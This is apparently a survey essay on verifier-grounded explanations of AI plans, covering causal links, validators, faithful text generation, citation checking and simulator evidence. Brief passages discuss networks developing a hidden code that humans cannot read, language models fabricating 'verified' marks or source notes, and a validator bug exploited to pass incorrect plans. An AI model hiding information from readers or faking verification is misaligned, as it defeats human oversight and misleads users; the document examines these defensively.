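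Marked steps are harder to interpret, because several steps may be able to supply the same fact. If the truck fills up twice before setting off, the rule above attributes the fuel to the first refuelling, since the second changes nothing. The first refuelling did fuel the truck, but the truck could have driven without it, because the second would then have filled the tank. Testing whether a step was necessary requires deleting it and running the validator again. Even this can mislead if steps are tested only one at a time, because the plan still works if either refuelling is deleted but fails if both are.

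Numeric conditions cause the opposite problem. Suppose driving needs 20 litres, the tank starts empty and each refuelling adds 10. The second refuelling makes the condition true, so the rule attributes it to that step alone, although the plan needs both. For quantities, an explanation should list every step that contributed to the level, not only the one that brought it to the threshold.

### An explanation of correctness from 1992

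Planning researchers used records of this kind long before language models. The robot Shakey, which carried out plans made by STRIPS, kept tables of which steps depended on which facts. In a film from the Stanford Research Institute, someone moves the boxes that Shakey is working with, and its control program uses the tables to recover and finish the plan.

Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, tell this story while introducing PRIAR, a system that adapted old plans to new tasks. (Three decades later, Kambhampati and his colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo.) PRIAR stored each plan with its validation structure, which they described as an explanation of the plan's correctness. Each entry, or validation, has four parts: an effect, the step that produces it, the condition it satisfies and the step that requires that condition. This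 is a causal link with the effect and the condition written separately.

A validation structure is consistent if every precondition and goal has a validation, no step between an effect and its use undoes that effect, and every validation belongs to a chain that ends at a goal. Breaking these rules gives missing, failing and unnecessary validations, respectively. Kambhampati and Hendler illustrate them with a plan for stacking block A on B and B on C. If A no longer has to be on B, the validation for that goal becomes unnecessary. If the new task requires A to be on another block, D, a validation is missing. If D is sitting on A at the start, the validation that relied on A being clear fails. PRIAR then removed the parts of the plan that were no longer needed, added tasks to fill the gaps and left the rest alone. In tests with blocks, this reduced planning effort by a factor of ten to a hundred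 compared with planning from scratch.

PRIAR recorded its validations while it planned, which a language model doesn't do. But Kambhampati and Hendler point out that one can also construct them from the finished plan. For simple kinds of action, this takes time polynomial in the plan's length, even if the plan leaves the order of some steps open. So any valid plan can have an explanation of correctness, including one written by a language model.

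### Smallest sets of rules that force a result

A different method expresses the starting state, the domain's rules and the plan as logical statements, and looks for a small group of them that settles the question. If the statements contradict each other, a solver can look for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a group of statements that cannot all be true together but could be if any one of them were removed. The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes such subsets as the usual way to explain why a logical problem has no solution.

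For the plan without refuelling, one such subset is:

1. The truck is not fuelled at the start.
2. A truck without fuel stays that way unless it refuels.
3. The first step is not refuelling.
4. The second step is driving.
5. Driving needs a fuelled truck.

All five statements are necessary for the conflict, and none is about the parcel or the road. VAL's report contains roughly the fourth and fifth, and the reader has to work out why the tank was still empty.

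Vasileiou, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Extracting Verified Action Theories from Informal Specifications via Explanation-Guided Refinement*, use these subsets to repair faulty domain models. Two details of their method are useful for explanations in general. They divide the statements into hard ones, which they take as given, and soft ones, which the explanation may cite. As they create each statement, they also attach a readable template to it, such as "Action stack(?x,?y) requires holding(?x)", so a program can turn the result into text without a language model.

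The method can also explain success. To show why a plan reaches the goal, one adds the statement that the goal is false at the end and looks for the conflict. But the result depends on what the encoding assumes. If it assumes that all four delivery steps happen, two statements are enough to explain success: the last step is unloading, and unloading puts the parcel at the clinic. This explanation leaves out fuel. For it to include the refuelling step, the encoding has to let a step take effect only if its preconditions hold. The subset must then show how each step became possible, and it contains much the same information as the causal links.

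Minimal subsets are also useful for questions that a replay can't answer, such as whether a shorter plan exists. *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* (2020) splits the claim that a plan is as short as possible into two parts, that the plan works and that the rules make it impossible to reach the goal any earlier. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) gives an algorithm for finding the smallest explanation of both parts. "Smallest" is a stronger requirement than "minimal", because a minimal subset only has to contain nothing superfluous, and another minimal subset may be smaller.

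Goals can conflict too. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* uses minimal unsolvable subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, though dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable. Suppose the dispatcher wants the parcel at the clinic, the truck back at the depot and a full tank at the end. Delivering the parcel conflicts with each of the other two goals, because the truck arrives with an empty tank and can't refuel there. A correction set is a minimal set of goals to give up so that the rest become achievable. It must include at least one goal from every conflict. Here the dispatcher can give up either the delivery or both the truck's return and the full tank. This answer is better than telling the dispatcher to fuel the truck at the clinic, but producing it requires a program that can prove that no plan exists.

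Causal links are usually better for explaining a step in a valid plan, since they take one pass to compute and follow the order of events. Minimal subsets are more useful for explaining why something is impossible.

### Causal links in a language-model planner

Links that can explain a finished plan might also help a language model write one. Liu and colleagues tried this in November 2026 with LLM-GRCR (goal-directed reasoning and critique-centric refinement). The system uses two models, both trained from the fairly small Qwen3.5-9B.

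The first model works backwards from the goals, picking an action that achieves one and recording the causal link. It treats the action's unmet preconditions as new goals and continues until everything traces back to the starting state. It then orders the actions, and VAL replays the plan. If the plan fails, a conventional program identifies the unmet condition, the type of fault and the steps involved. The second model uses this diagnosis to insert, delete, replace or move individual actions, for up to three rounds.

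Liu and colleagues created the first model's training examples by replaying correct plans and recovering the support relations, much as in the algorithm above. For the second model, they damaged correct plans by removing a supplier, swapping two dependent steps or inserting an action that undid something.

The system was tested on 480 problems from eight planning domains. The percentages solved are listed below. Plan-SFT is the same base model trained to write plans without links.

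| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-SFT | 92.5 | 79.4 | 56.9 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.0 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 99.4 | 90.0 | 78.8 | 89.4 |
| LLM-GRCR | 96.3 | 93.8 | 82.5 | 90.8 |

The lead over Kimi-K2.5 is seven problems, which could easily be chance, and Kimi-K2.5 had no special training for these domains. The gain over Plan-SFT is much more convincing, especially on hard problems, where the plans have more than 80 steps.

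The links' contribution to this gain is less clear. Without the repair rounds, the system solved 81.7% of the problems, and without the causal representation as well, it solved 79.4%. This difference is small on average, but the effect varied widely by domain. The links raised the success rate from 38% to 75% in Blocksworld and from 63% to 95% in Satellite, but lowered it from 80% to 62% in Logistics and from 82% to 62% in Miconic, a domain about lifts. Writing out dependencies seems to help with some kinds of problem and hinder others.

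The evidence for using diagnoses in repair is better. Three rounds of repair raised the overall success rate from 81.7% to 90.8%. Editing the faulty part gained 9.2 percentage points, while rewriting the whole plan from comparable feedback gained 6.7. Rewriting did better in the first round and then levelled off. But Liu and colleagues did not compare their diagnoses with a simple instruction to try again, so the experiment doesn't show how much the detail contributed.

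An explanation should use links recomputed from the replay of the final plan, rather than those the first model writes while planning. Because a language model generates the latter, they can be wrong even when the plan is valid. For instance, a link might attribute a fact to the starting state when an earlier step supplied it. Training rewarded the model for consistent links, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular link is correct.

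### Can the validator be wrong?

A validator is a program and may have bugs, although the discussion so far has assumed that it applies the rules perfectly. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, argue that a validator should be much simpler than a planner so that people can inspect it. VAL has become harder to inspect. It covers actions with durations and quantities that change continuously, and its C++ code is difficult to compare with the definitions it is meant to implement.

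Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that the plan validator VAL could confuse two different facts. If an action needed (P OA OB) and the state contained (P O AOB), both of which read "POAOB" without the spaces, VAL accepted the precondition as true. They used this bug to construct incorrect plans that VAL approved. VAL also rejected some valid plans containing an action without preconditions, and it crashed on 111 problems from past planning competitions. Wrongly accepting a plan is the most serious of these bugs for explanations, because the record would then support a false statement, such as that a truck had fuel when a different truck did.

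These bugs involved unusual names and crashes, and the competition problems had not exposed the false approvals. This is a reason to prove a validator correct instead of only testing it, as Abdulaziz and Lammich did. They defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that their validator accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. Their definition takes 50 lines, compared with 224 in VAL, so people can read it and judge whether it is right. The validator is also fast enough to use. On competition problems it never took more than five seconds, while INVAL, an unverified validator written to be easy to read, took up to 51 seconds.

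The proof doesn't cover the parser, which reads the PDDL files, or the code that displays the result. The validator also supports only some of PDDL's features, though these are enough for most competition problems. Abdulaziz and Koller later produced a verified validator for plans whose actions take time. It needed less than a second for each plan they tested and always gave the same result as VAL, which is reassuring about VAL, at least on ordinary problems. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2020) published the classical definitions and checkers in an open archive as *AI Planning Languages Semantics*, so a system can run a verified validator alongside VAL and hold back any plan on which their results differ.

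The theorem guarantees the verdict, but it doesn't cover the wording of error messages or a separate program that extracts causal links. A few lines of code can check every link before an explanation uses it. The supplier must come before the step that needs the fact, it must make the fact true (or the fact must hold at the start), and no step in between may make the fact false.

Claims that no plan exists need more care, because there is no plan to replay. Abdulaziz and Kurz, in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, compared a leading planner with one they had proved correct, and found that the leading planner sometimes wrongly reported that a problem had no solution of a certain length. If an explanation relied on such a report, the dispatcher might read that no shorter plan was possible when one existed. It is safer to have the planner produce a certificate, a proof that a separate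 program can check. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends verified checking of such certificates to problems in which actions take time.

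## Putting verified facts into words without adding to them

A person or program has to turn "Refuel → truck fuelled → Drive" into an English sentence for the dispatcher. This step can introduce errors even when the verdict and every causal link are correct.

### How a true record becomes a false sentence

Here are four ways to misdescribe the plan load, refuel, drive, unload:

| Error | Sentence | What the record contains |
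|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "The truck fills up at the diesel pump." | no pump and no type of fuel |
| Wrong step or object | "Loading gets the truck ready to drive." | refuelling supplies the fuel for driving |
| Dropped qualifier | "After step 2, the truck has fuel." | the truck has fuel only until it drives |
| Suggested cause | "Now that the parcel is on board, the truck can refuel." | no link between loading and refuelling |

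The error in the last sentence is the hardest to catch because the parcel is on board and the truck can refuel, as the sentence says. But "now that" wrongly implies that the truck couldn't have refuelled before the parcel was loaded.

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, had people mark every error in 21 basketball reports that neural networks had written from match statistics. They found 418, about 20 per report. Most were wrong numbers, names or words, but 19 were context errors, which lead the reader to a false conclusion. In their example, one sentence gives a Grizzlies player's score and the next states that Isaiah Thomas added 15 points. The number is right, but the wording implies that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, when he played for the other team.

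Thomson and Reiter count a statement as correct if it is true in the world, even if the system had no data about it and was right by luck. They think this is closer to what users want. A verifier-grounded explanation needs a stricter standard, so it cannot call a clinic distant without verified data, even if the clinic is far away. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) makes a useful distinction by labelling statements that contradict the data separately from those that cannot be checked against it.

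Language models can easily lose qualifiers when they shorten a text. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Even when prompted for accuracy, three of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26–73% of cases. Those models are now old, and a research paper is much longer than a validation record. Still, explanations of plans depend on similar qualifiers, such as "in this plan" and "according to the domain model".

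### Fixed templates

The safest method is to have an ordinary program fill in a template, such as "[step] makes [fact] true, which [later step] needs". If the program fills the slots correctly, the explanation will not contain invented details.

Canal, Krivić and colleagues (2022) describe a more flexible version in *PlanVerb*. Someone who knows the domain tags each action with a verb, a subject and other parts of a sentence. A program then conjugates the verbs and uses the plan's causal links to join actions with set phrases such as "which will allow me to". Fixed rules still determine the wording, although Canal and colleagues distinguish this from pre-written templates. In a survey of 42 people, more than 80% correctly answered questions about why a plan included certain actions when they had a summary with these causal phrases, compared with about half when they had a step-by-step description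 without them.

Text generated by rules can also mislead. PlanVerb's most abstract setting leaves out any detail that the tags don't mark as required, so a sentence about handing over post in the kitchen corridor omits the corridor. The program also picks its linking phrases at random, although they don't all mean the same thing. "Refuelling allows the truck to drive" reports a causal link, while "The truck refuels so that it can drive" could also sound like a claim about what the planner intended. When the planner is a language model, the causal link doesn't establish that intention.

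A language model can reduce the work of writing the tags. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write PDDL actions and an English description of each new kind of fact, so that people who don't know PDDL could find mistakes. Templates could reuse these descriptions, but a person should check them first. If the description of "road from depot to clinic" were "the road is clear of traffic", every sentence about the road would contain the same false claim, though the mistake would need fixing only once.

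### A language model that sees only the record

Templates produce stiff text and handle unanticipated questions poorly. The obvious alternative is to give a language model the relevant facts and tell it to use only those.

Large models are now good at putting facts into words without adding to them. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models sets of one to nine facts to express in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian. Another model, Kimi K3, rated how faithful each text was on a scale from 1 to 5. In English, the two largest models averaged 4.97. Across all four languages, each type of error, such as adding a fact or reversing a relation, appeared in at most about 1% of these two models' texts. The three smallest models added unsupported information in 4–13% of texts and omitted facts in 7–10%.

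Some of the facts were deliberately false, to test whether the models would "correct" them. False facts lowered the average rating by only 0.05 points, but the models did correct some of them. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. Telling the models to treat every fact as authoritative made almost no difference to the ratings. Explanations of plans might have the same problem, because domain models often simplify the world. For example, a language model might write that the truck still has some fuel left at the clinic, since real tanks last longer than one trip.

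The ratings depend on which model is the judge. On the same texts, DeepSeek V4 Pro's penalty for false facts was three to four times as large as Kimi's, and its ratings matched human ratings less closely.

Faithfulness also generally fell as the number of facts rose. The largest sets had nine facts, as many as the small delivery plan has causal links, and an 80-step plan has far more links. It therefore makes sense for a program to select the few links that answer the question before the language model writes anything.

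### Checking the text afterwards

Even at an error rate of 1%, the dispatcher cannot tell which explanations contain errors, so a system can check each one against the record before displaying it.

Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, compare data and text by labelling each fact as correct, incorrect, omitted or extra, where "extra" means that the fact appears only in the text. They tested models on F1, a score that falls with both missed errors and false alarms. Prompted without special training, GPT-5.1 scored 82% on omitted facts and 78% on incorrect facts, but only 18% on extra facts. A Qwen3-14B model they trained for the task scored 97%, 97% and 81% on the same three labels, in that order.

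Extra facts are harder to detect because the checker can't tell from the record where to look. The model also has to write out the extra fact in a set format, not just notice it, which probably lowers the untrained model's score. Even so, asking a general-purpose model whether a text is faithful seems to work worst for extra facts, the error that matters most here.

A system can test causal claims by running experiments. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a method in which a language model drafts an explanation of a model's behaviour, splits it into separate claims and plans a test that could prove each one false. The prompt includes a warning against inferring causes from patterns alone. To test the claim that a plan depends on a refuelling step, a system might delete that step and run the validator again.

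### Rebuilding the record from the explanation

Another way to check an explanation is to see whether someone could reconstruct the record from the text alone. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) built a system on this idea in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*. A certificate is a record that a verification program produces as evidence that a system does or doesn't have some property. For example, it might list the states through which a payment process can pass from an identity check to settlement.

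The system works in three steps:

1. A neural network turns the certificate C into an explanation.
2. A second network, which sees only the explanation, rebuilds a certificate C′.
3. An ordinary program extracts the set of facts from each certificate, F(C) and F(C′), and compares them.

The first network can copy names straight from the certificate instead of spelling them out itself. The probability that it writes word w next is

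P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · P_copy(w),

where P_vocab covers its ordinary vocabulary and P_copy covers the words in the certificate. After training, p_gen is close to 0 for the names of states and close to 1 for the English around them.

The comparison gives two scores:

soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|

Soundness is the share of rebuilt facts that were in the original, and completeness is the share of original facts that survived the round trip. (The soundness and completeness of a planning system are different properties.)

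In this example, F(C) contains the parcel plan's four links between steps or to the goal: refuel → drive, drive → unload, load → unload and unload → goal. We assume the second network reads each text correctly.

| Explanation | Rebuilt links | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The truck loads the parcel and refuels so that it can drive to the clinic and unload." | load → drive (wrong); refuel → drive; drive → unload | 2/3 | 2/4 |
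| "Refuelling lets the truck drive to the clinic, which lets it unload." | refuel → drive; drive → unload | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| The second explanation, plus "Loading put the parcel on board for unloading, and unloading achieves the goal." | all four | 4/4 | 4/4 |

The first explanation fails because it makes loading a condition for driving. The second leaves out half the links, but it is still a good answer to "why does the truck refuel?" Rodriguez and colleagues likewise always require soundness but let completeness vary. An explanation of a long path can skip some states, but if a proof depends on a whole set of states, leaving one out can invalidate the argument.

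The two networks learned together from 5,841 certificates, each paired with an explanation written from a template. Training rewarded the first network for matching these texts and for passing the round trip. Networks trained this way might develop a private code, hiding information in the text that no human reader could find. To test for this, Rodriguez and colleagues altered the explanations before the second network read them. The share that passed fell from 61.7% to 6.2% when they shuffled the words, to 17.1% when they swapped two state names and to zero when they substituted random words. The second network clearly uses the names and their order, but these results don't prove that it understands every sentence as a person would.

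### What the 90% success rate measures

The test used 420 certificates, 35 from each of 12 categories. An explanation passed only if the rebuilt certificate contained no wrong facts. For comparison, Rodriguez and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) as the writer of the explanation and the rebuilder of the certificate. The best combination used Opus 4.5 for both.

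| Method | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Best language-model combination | 76.1% |
| Trained networks, one fixed setting | 61.7% |
| Trained networks, best setting for each category | 78.6% |
| Trained networks, choosing among 37 settings | 90.0% |
| Trained networks, tested on unfamiliar templates | 82.4% |

The headline comparison is 90.0% against 76.1%, but the trained networks had a selection step that the language models didn't. For the harder categories, the system wrote an explanation with each of 37 settings and kept the one with the highest completeness. This is legitimate in practice, because the original certificate is always available and all 37 versions take only about 0.185 seconds. But the result doesn't show that the small network writes more faithful explanations than Opus 4.5, since it did worse with a single setting.

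Some of the language models' failures were also harmless. For example, Opus 4.5 wrote "CounterPartyExposure" for "CounterpartyExposure", and the program counted it as an invented state, though no reader would have been misled. Copying names avoids this problem, which is an advantage when a name has to match a database.

The trained system's 42 failures look more like the errors in the parcel examples. In 20 of them, the explanation gave a state the wrong role, much like attributing the fuel to loading. Another 14 left out states, and eight described the structure wrongly, for instance by presenting a repeating cycle as the path that leads to it. Of the 42 failures, 33 involved a single wrong fact.

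The second network also makes mistakes. Even from the correct reference explanations, it failed to rebuild 3.6% of the certificates soundly, so Rodriguez and colleagues call 90.0% a lower bound on the true rate. That follows only if the network never makes the opposite error of rebuilding the right certificate from a wrong or ambiguous text, and they accept that they cannot fully rule this out. Trying 37 versions gives such an error more chances to occur.

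A deeper limitation is that the comparison covers only what the fact set can represent. Given the explanation "The truck refuels because the clinic is far away, and this lets it drive there and unload," the second network would rebuild the same two links as before, and soundness would be 2/2. The remark about distance would be lost in the rebuilding because the record cannot represent it.

The financial system has the same weakness. The facts that its program extracts do not include the certificate's yes-or-no verdict, so an explanation could name every state correctly, reverse the conclusion and still pass. The training texts also include details that are not in the certificates. In one example, the certificate for a failed search contains a single state, but its text describes the process exploring nearby states without finding a path. A network trained on such texts can learn to add similar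 details, and the round trip will not detect them.

The certificates all came from financial compliance, with a fixed vocabulary of 207 state names, and a new domain would require retraining. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest planning as a natural next step but have not tested it. They propose using a validator such as VAL and requiring the rebuilt plan to have the same actions and causal structure. A planning version would also need to number the steps, since a plan may include two drives, only one of which uses the fuel from a particular stop. It would also have to delete or label any words that had no effect on the rebuilt record.

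### Do model-written citations hold up?

Labels could be simple to produce if the language model could be trusted to cite its own sources, for example by writing "(validation record, step 2)" after a sentence about refuelling. Recent evidence from web research gives reason to doubt that it can.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with links. They extracted each claim, fetched the page it cited and had a language model judge whether the page supported the claim. Among the 11 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of each model's links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims, depending on the model. More searching lowered this rate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude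 Opus 4.6.

These figures may be somewhat harsh because the method applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the model had cited the link only for the last one. Newer models may also do better. But the pattern is worrying because readers tend to stop checking once they see a working link to a relevant page.

*GenProve* (2026) describes how such labels go wrong when a model writes them sentence by sentence. Some sentences get no label, some labels drift away from their sentences, and others point to the wrong place in a relevant source.

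Training can help a lot. In *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a model that answers questions about images attaches a record to every sentence. The record identifies the tool call, the evidence and whether the sentence quotes the evidence, condenses it or infers something from it. A verifier checks that the call happened, that the evidence is genuine and that it supports the sentence in the stated way. During reinforcement learning, a single bad record reduced the reward for the whole answer to zero. This raised the accuracy of the records from 77.5% to 93.6%.

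A validation record is easier to cite than a web page because it is short, its steps are numbered, and a program can look up whether step 2 supplies the fuel for step 3. It is also useful to distinguish quotes from the record, such as "The truck was not fuelled at the start", from inferences that need a further check, such as "No delivery would have been possible without refuelling".

### Labels that the language model cannot set

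The word "verified" in a text is weak evidence that a claim was checked if the model can write the word itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formal reason, which is that the text alone can't show whether it came from a trusted tool or an imitator if either could have produced it. Proof of origin has to come from outside the text, for instance from a code that the tool computes with a secret key. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends storing the source of each claim as separate data that a program can check, because a model can fabricate a source note in the text.

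Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, shows how this can work for statistics. The language model writes each number with a pointer to an entry in a database. The program that displays the answer looks up the entry, compares the two values and decides on the mark:

- A number that matches its entry appears as verified.
- A number without a pointer is "bare" and appears without a mark.
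- A number that has a pointer but fails the comparison gets a warning.

A tick typed by the model has no effect. The operator can choose how strict the comparison is. One option accepts an approximate number only if the text includes a word such as "about", so the number loses its mark if the model drops the qualifier.

According to Solatorio, the mark shows that a number matches the database, but not that the database is right or that the reasoning around the number is sound. The method also depends on the model attaching pointers, so correct numbers without them stay unmarked.

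The same scheme would suit explanations of plans, with causal links in place of numbers. It would need labels for claims instead of whole sentences, since one sentence can mix several kinds. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026), a system for financial text, splits a sentence about revenue and net income into two claims, and then supports, flags or blocks each one separately. For the truck, the result might look like this:

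| Claim | Label | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The truck was not fuelled at the start. | Assumed | starting state |
| Driving needs a fuelled truck. | Assumed | domain model |
| Refuelling at step 2 supplied the fuel for driving at step 3. | Checked | causal link from the replay |
| The clinic is far away. | Model's own statement | none |

The first two claims are "assumed" because the validator takes the starting state and the rules as given. It establishes the third by replaying the plan from that state under those rules, so the third claim is only as reliable as the first two. Words such as "because" and "so" also need support. The causal link from refuelling to driving supports "the truck refuelled, so it could drive", but no link supports "the truck loaded the parcel, so it could refuel".

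A language model that splits the text into claims can miss one, so any text that has not been matched to a check should count as the model's own statement by default. A simpler design, which avoids most of this problem, is to have a program write the checked and assumed claims from templates and to show the model's remarks separately, under a label the model cannot change.

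## What simulators, tool contracts and policy rules can certify

A validator needs a domain model, and many tasks don't have one. A delivery company might have a traffic simulator but no list of the conditions under which a truck can use each road. An airline might have a booking system and a policy document but no formal account of everything a cancellation changes. Programs can still check plans in these settings, and explanations can cite the results, but those results support different claims than a causal link does.

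### What a clean run shows

A simulator takes a state and an action and computes what happens next. Given the parcel plan, it simulates loading, refuelling, driving and unloading, perhaps with random traffic and breakdowns, and reports whether the parcel arrived. A successful run supports only a claim about that run, such as "In a simulated trip on a dry weekday morning, the plan delivered the parcel." It doesn't give a reason for any step. For example, the simulator's code may well stop a truck that has no fuel, but a successful run doesn't reveal that rule.

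If nothing in the simulator is random, repeating the run adds no information. If traffic and breakdowns vary, repeated runs limit how often the plan can be failing. Suppose the plan fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

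(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 100 clean runs, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. This means that if the true rate were higher than the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. A bound of 1% takes 300 clean runs, and 0.1% takes 3,000.

Drug researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its role in drug regulation. A clean record also depends on what people looked for. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero. Likewise, if the delivery simulator doesn't track temperature, the medicine could have spoiled in all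 100 clean runs.

The bound also assumes that someone chose the plan before testing it. A planning loop breaks this assumption if the language model keeps proposing plans until one passes. Suppose it proposes 20 plans that each fail 3% of the time. Each has about a 5% chance of 100 clean runs, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 62%. The simplest remedy is to run the chosen plan another 100 times and cite only the new runs. Without new runs, the bound has to allow for all 20 candidates, which raises it from 3% to about 6%.

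### From the simulator to the road

The 3/n bound applies to the failure rate on simulated trips. Running more simulations reduces uncertainty about that rate, but not about how much it differs from the real failure rate. If the simulator doesn't model ice, a million runs without a failure provide no evidence about how the system performs on icy mornings.

Real trials are needed to estimate the difference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, test a robot's control program on a small number of real set-ups, simulate the same set-ups, and then simulate many more. If Yᵢ is the real score on set-up i and fᵢ is the simulated score, then

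estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (Yᵢ − fᵢ) over the paired set-ups.

In one experiment, a robot arm trained to pick up a tomato had to handle other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Real tests with 60 objects gave a 90% confidence interval 0.187 wide for its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the interval to 0.160. In another experiment, the real and simulated scores were almost unrelated (correlation about −0.05), and simulation didn't help.

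If the plan succeeds in every simulated run, every fᵢ is 1 and the formula's estimate reduces to the average real score, so a perfect simulated record adds nothing to the estimate. An honest explanation would be "None of 100 simulated trips failed, but nobody has compared the simulator with this road."

Simulators may be more useful for comparing plans than for predicting failure rates, because a simulator that is too optimistic about both plans can still rank them correctly. *One Life to Learn* (2025) tested this with a world model, a simulator that a program had learned by exploring an environment. In each of three scenarios, the learned model and the true environment agreed on which of two plans was better. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Such a comparison supports the claim that plan A did better than plan B in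 the simulator, but not an estimate of either plan's real chance of success.

### Finding a missing precondition by experiment

Suppose the dispatcher suggests skipping the refuelling stop. The simulator can show a truck that doesn't move, but the dispatcher wants to know why. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, developed a way to find the reason by experiment. People first supply a vocabulary of concepts, such as "the truck is fuelled", and a trained classifier detects each concept in the simulator's states. When an action fails, the program does the following:

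1. It lists the concepts that are absent from the failing state.
2. It samples similar states and tries the action in each one.
3. If the action works in a state where a listed concept is absent, it crosses that concept off.

Suppose driving fails when the tank is empty, the headlights are off and there is no passenger. A sampled trip with the headlights off rules out the headlights as the cause, and one without a passenger rules out the missing passenger. "The truck is fuelled" remains a possible explanation because the truck never drives without fuel. If the program rules out every concept, it reports that the vocabulary cannot explain the failure.

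A concept might also survive by luck, so the method attaches a probability. An irrelevant concept that is true in a share q of all states will appear in k working states in a row with probability qᵏ. If the odds are even at the start and the classifiers make no mistakes, the probability that a surviving concept is a real precondition is

1 / (1 + qᵏ).

If half of all states have a fuelled truck, five working states are enough for a probability of 97%. If 99% of states do, five working states give only 51%, and it takes about 345 to reach 97%. Similarly, in the experiments, the program found the correct precondition for one failed move in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* but gave it a probability of only 51%, because that condition was true in most states. The program identified the correct reason in every test, including those that used variants of the puzzle game Sokoban.

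The formula assumes that an irrelevant concept is no more common in states where the action works than in other states. A fuel gauge breaks this assumption because it reads above empty whenever the truck has fuel. No sample would rule out the concept "the gauge reads above empty", so the dispatcher might be told to fix the gauge. If people can edit the simulator's states, they can test the two concepts separately by filling the tank, setting the gauge to empty and trying to drive.

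The method can also explain why an alternative that works is worse. In one example, a player suggests attacking a skull instead of jumping over it, and the explanation is that attacking has a cost of at least 500 when the skull is on the left. The program estimates this minimum from the lowest cost it has sampled, so an unsampled case could have a lower cost.

A domain model can support the explanation "driving requires fuel", while a simulator supports a more tentative one: "Driving failed with an empty tank. In all five similar situations where driving worked, the truck had fuel, so fuel is probably required." In a small study by Sreedharan and colleagues, 19 of 20 students found an explanation that included the missing precondition more useful than one that gave only the failed action and the state.

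### When a language model proposes the rules

*PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to build a whole domain model by trial and error. Given the scene, the language model proposes a plan and runs it in a simulator or on a robot. When an action fails without an error message, the language model proposes a possible cause. It then proposes preconditions and effects for every action, and a conventional planner searches for a plan that reaches the goal under those rules. If the planner finds none, or its plan fails when carried out, the cycle repeats.

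The system, which used GPT-4o by default, completed 74% of tasks in ALFRED, a simulated household, compared with 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it planned directly. Removing the guessed error messages lowered the F1 score of the learned rules from 91 to 64.

PSALM-V keeps a "belief" between 0 and 1 for each proposed condition, which tracks how consistently the language model has proposed it. A condition normally gets a belief of 1 the first time the model proposes it. The belief falls to 0.8 if the model leaves the condition out of the next proposal, and to 0.66 if the model proposes the opposite. This makes it quite different from the probability in *Bridging the Gap*. The system sensibly uses the belief to decide which rules to try next, but an explanation that presented a belief of 1 as "100% confidence" would be badly misleading.

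A successful plan doesn't prove that the learned rules are correct. Suppose the language model wrongly concludes that a truck can drive only with a parcel on board. The plan "load, refuel, drive, unload" would still work, both under the learned rules and in practice. But a program that extracted causal links from those rules would falsely report that loading made driving possible. To test a learned precondition, someone has to try the action when the precondition isn't met, here by driving an empty truck.

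Correct rules don't guarantee success in the physical world. In three tests with a robot arm and blocks, PSALM-V recovered every precondition and effect, but the robot met only two-thirds of the goal conditions on average. The arm sometimes failed to carry out a move that the rules allowed.

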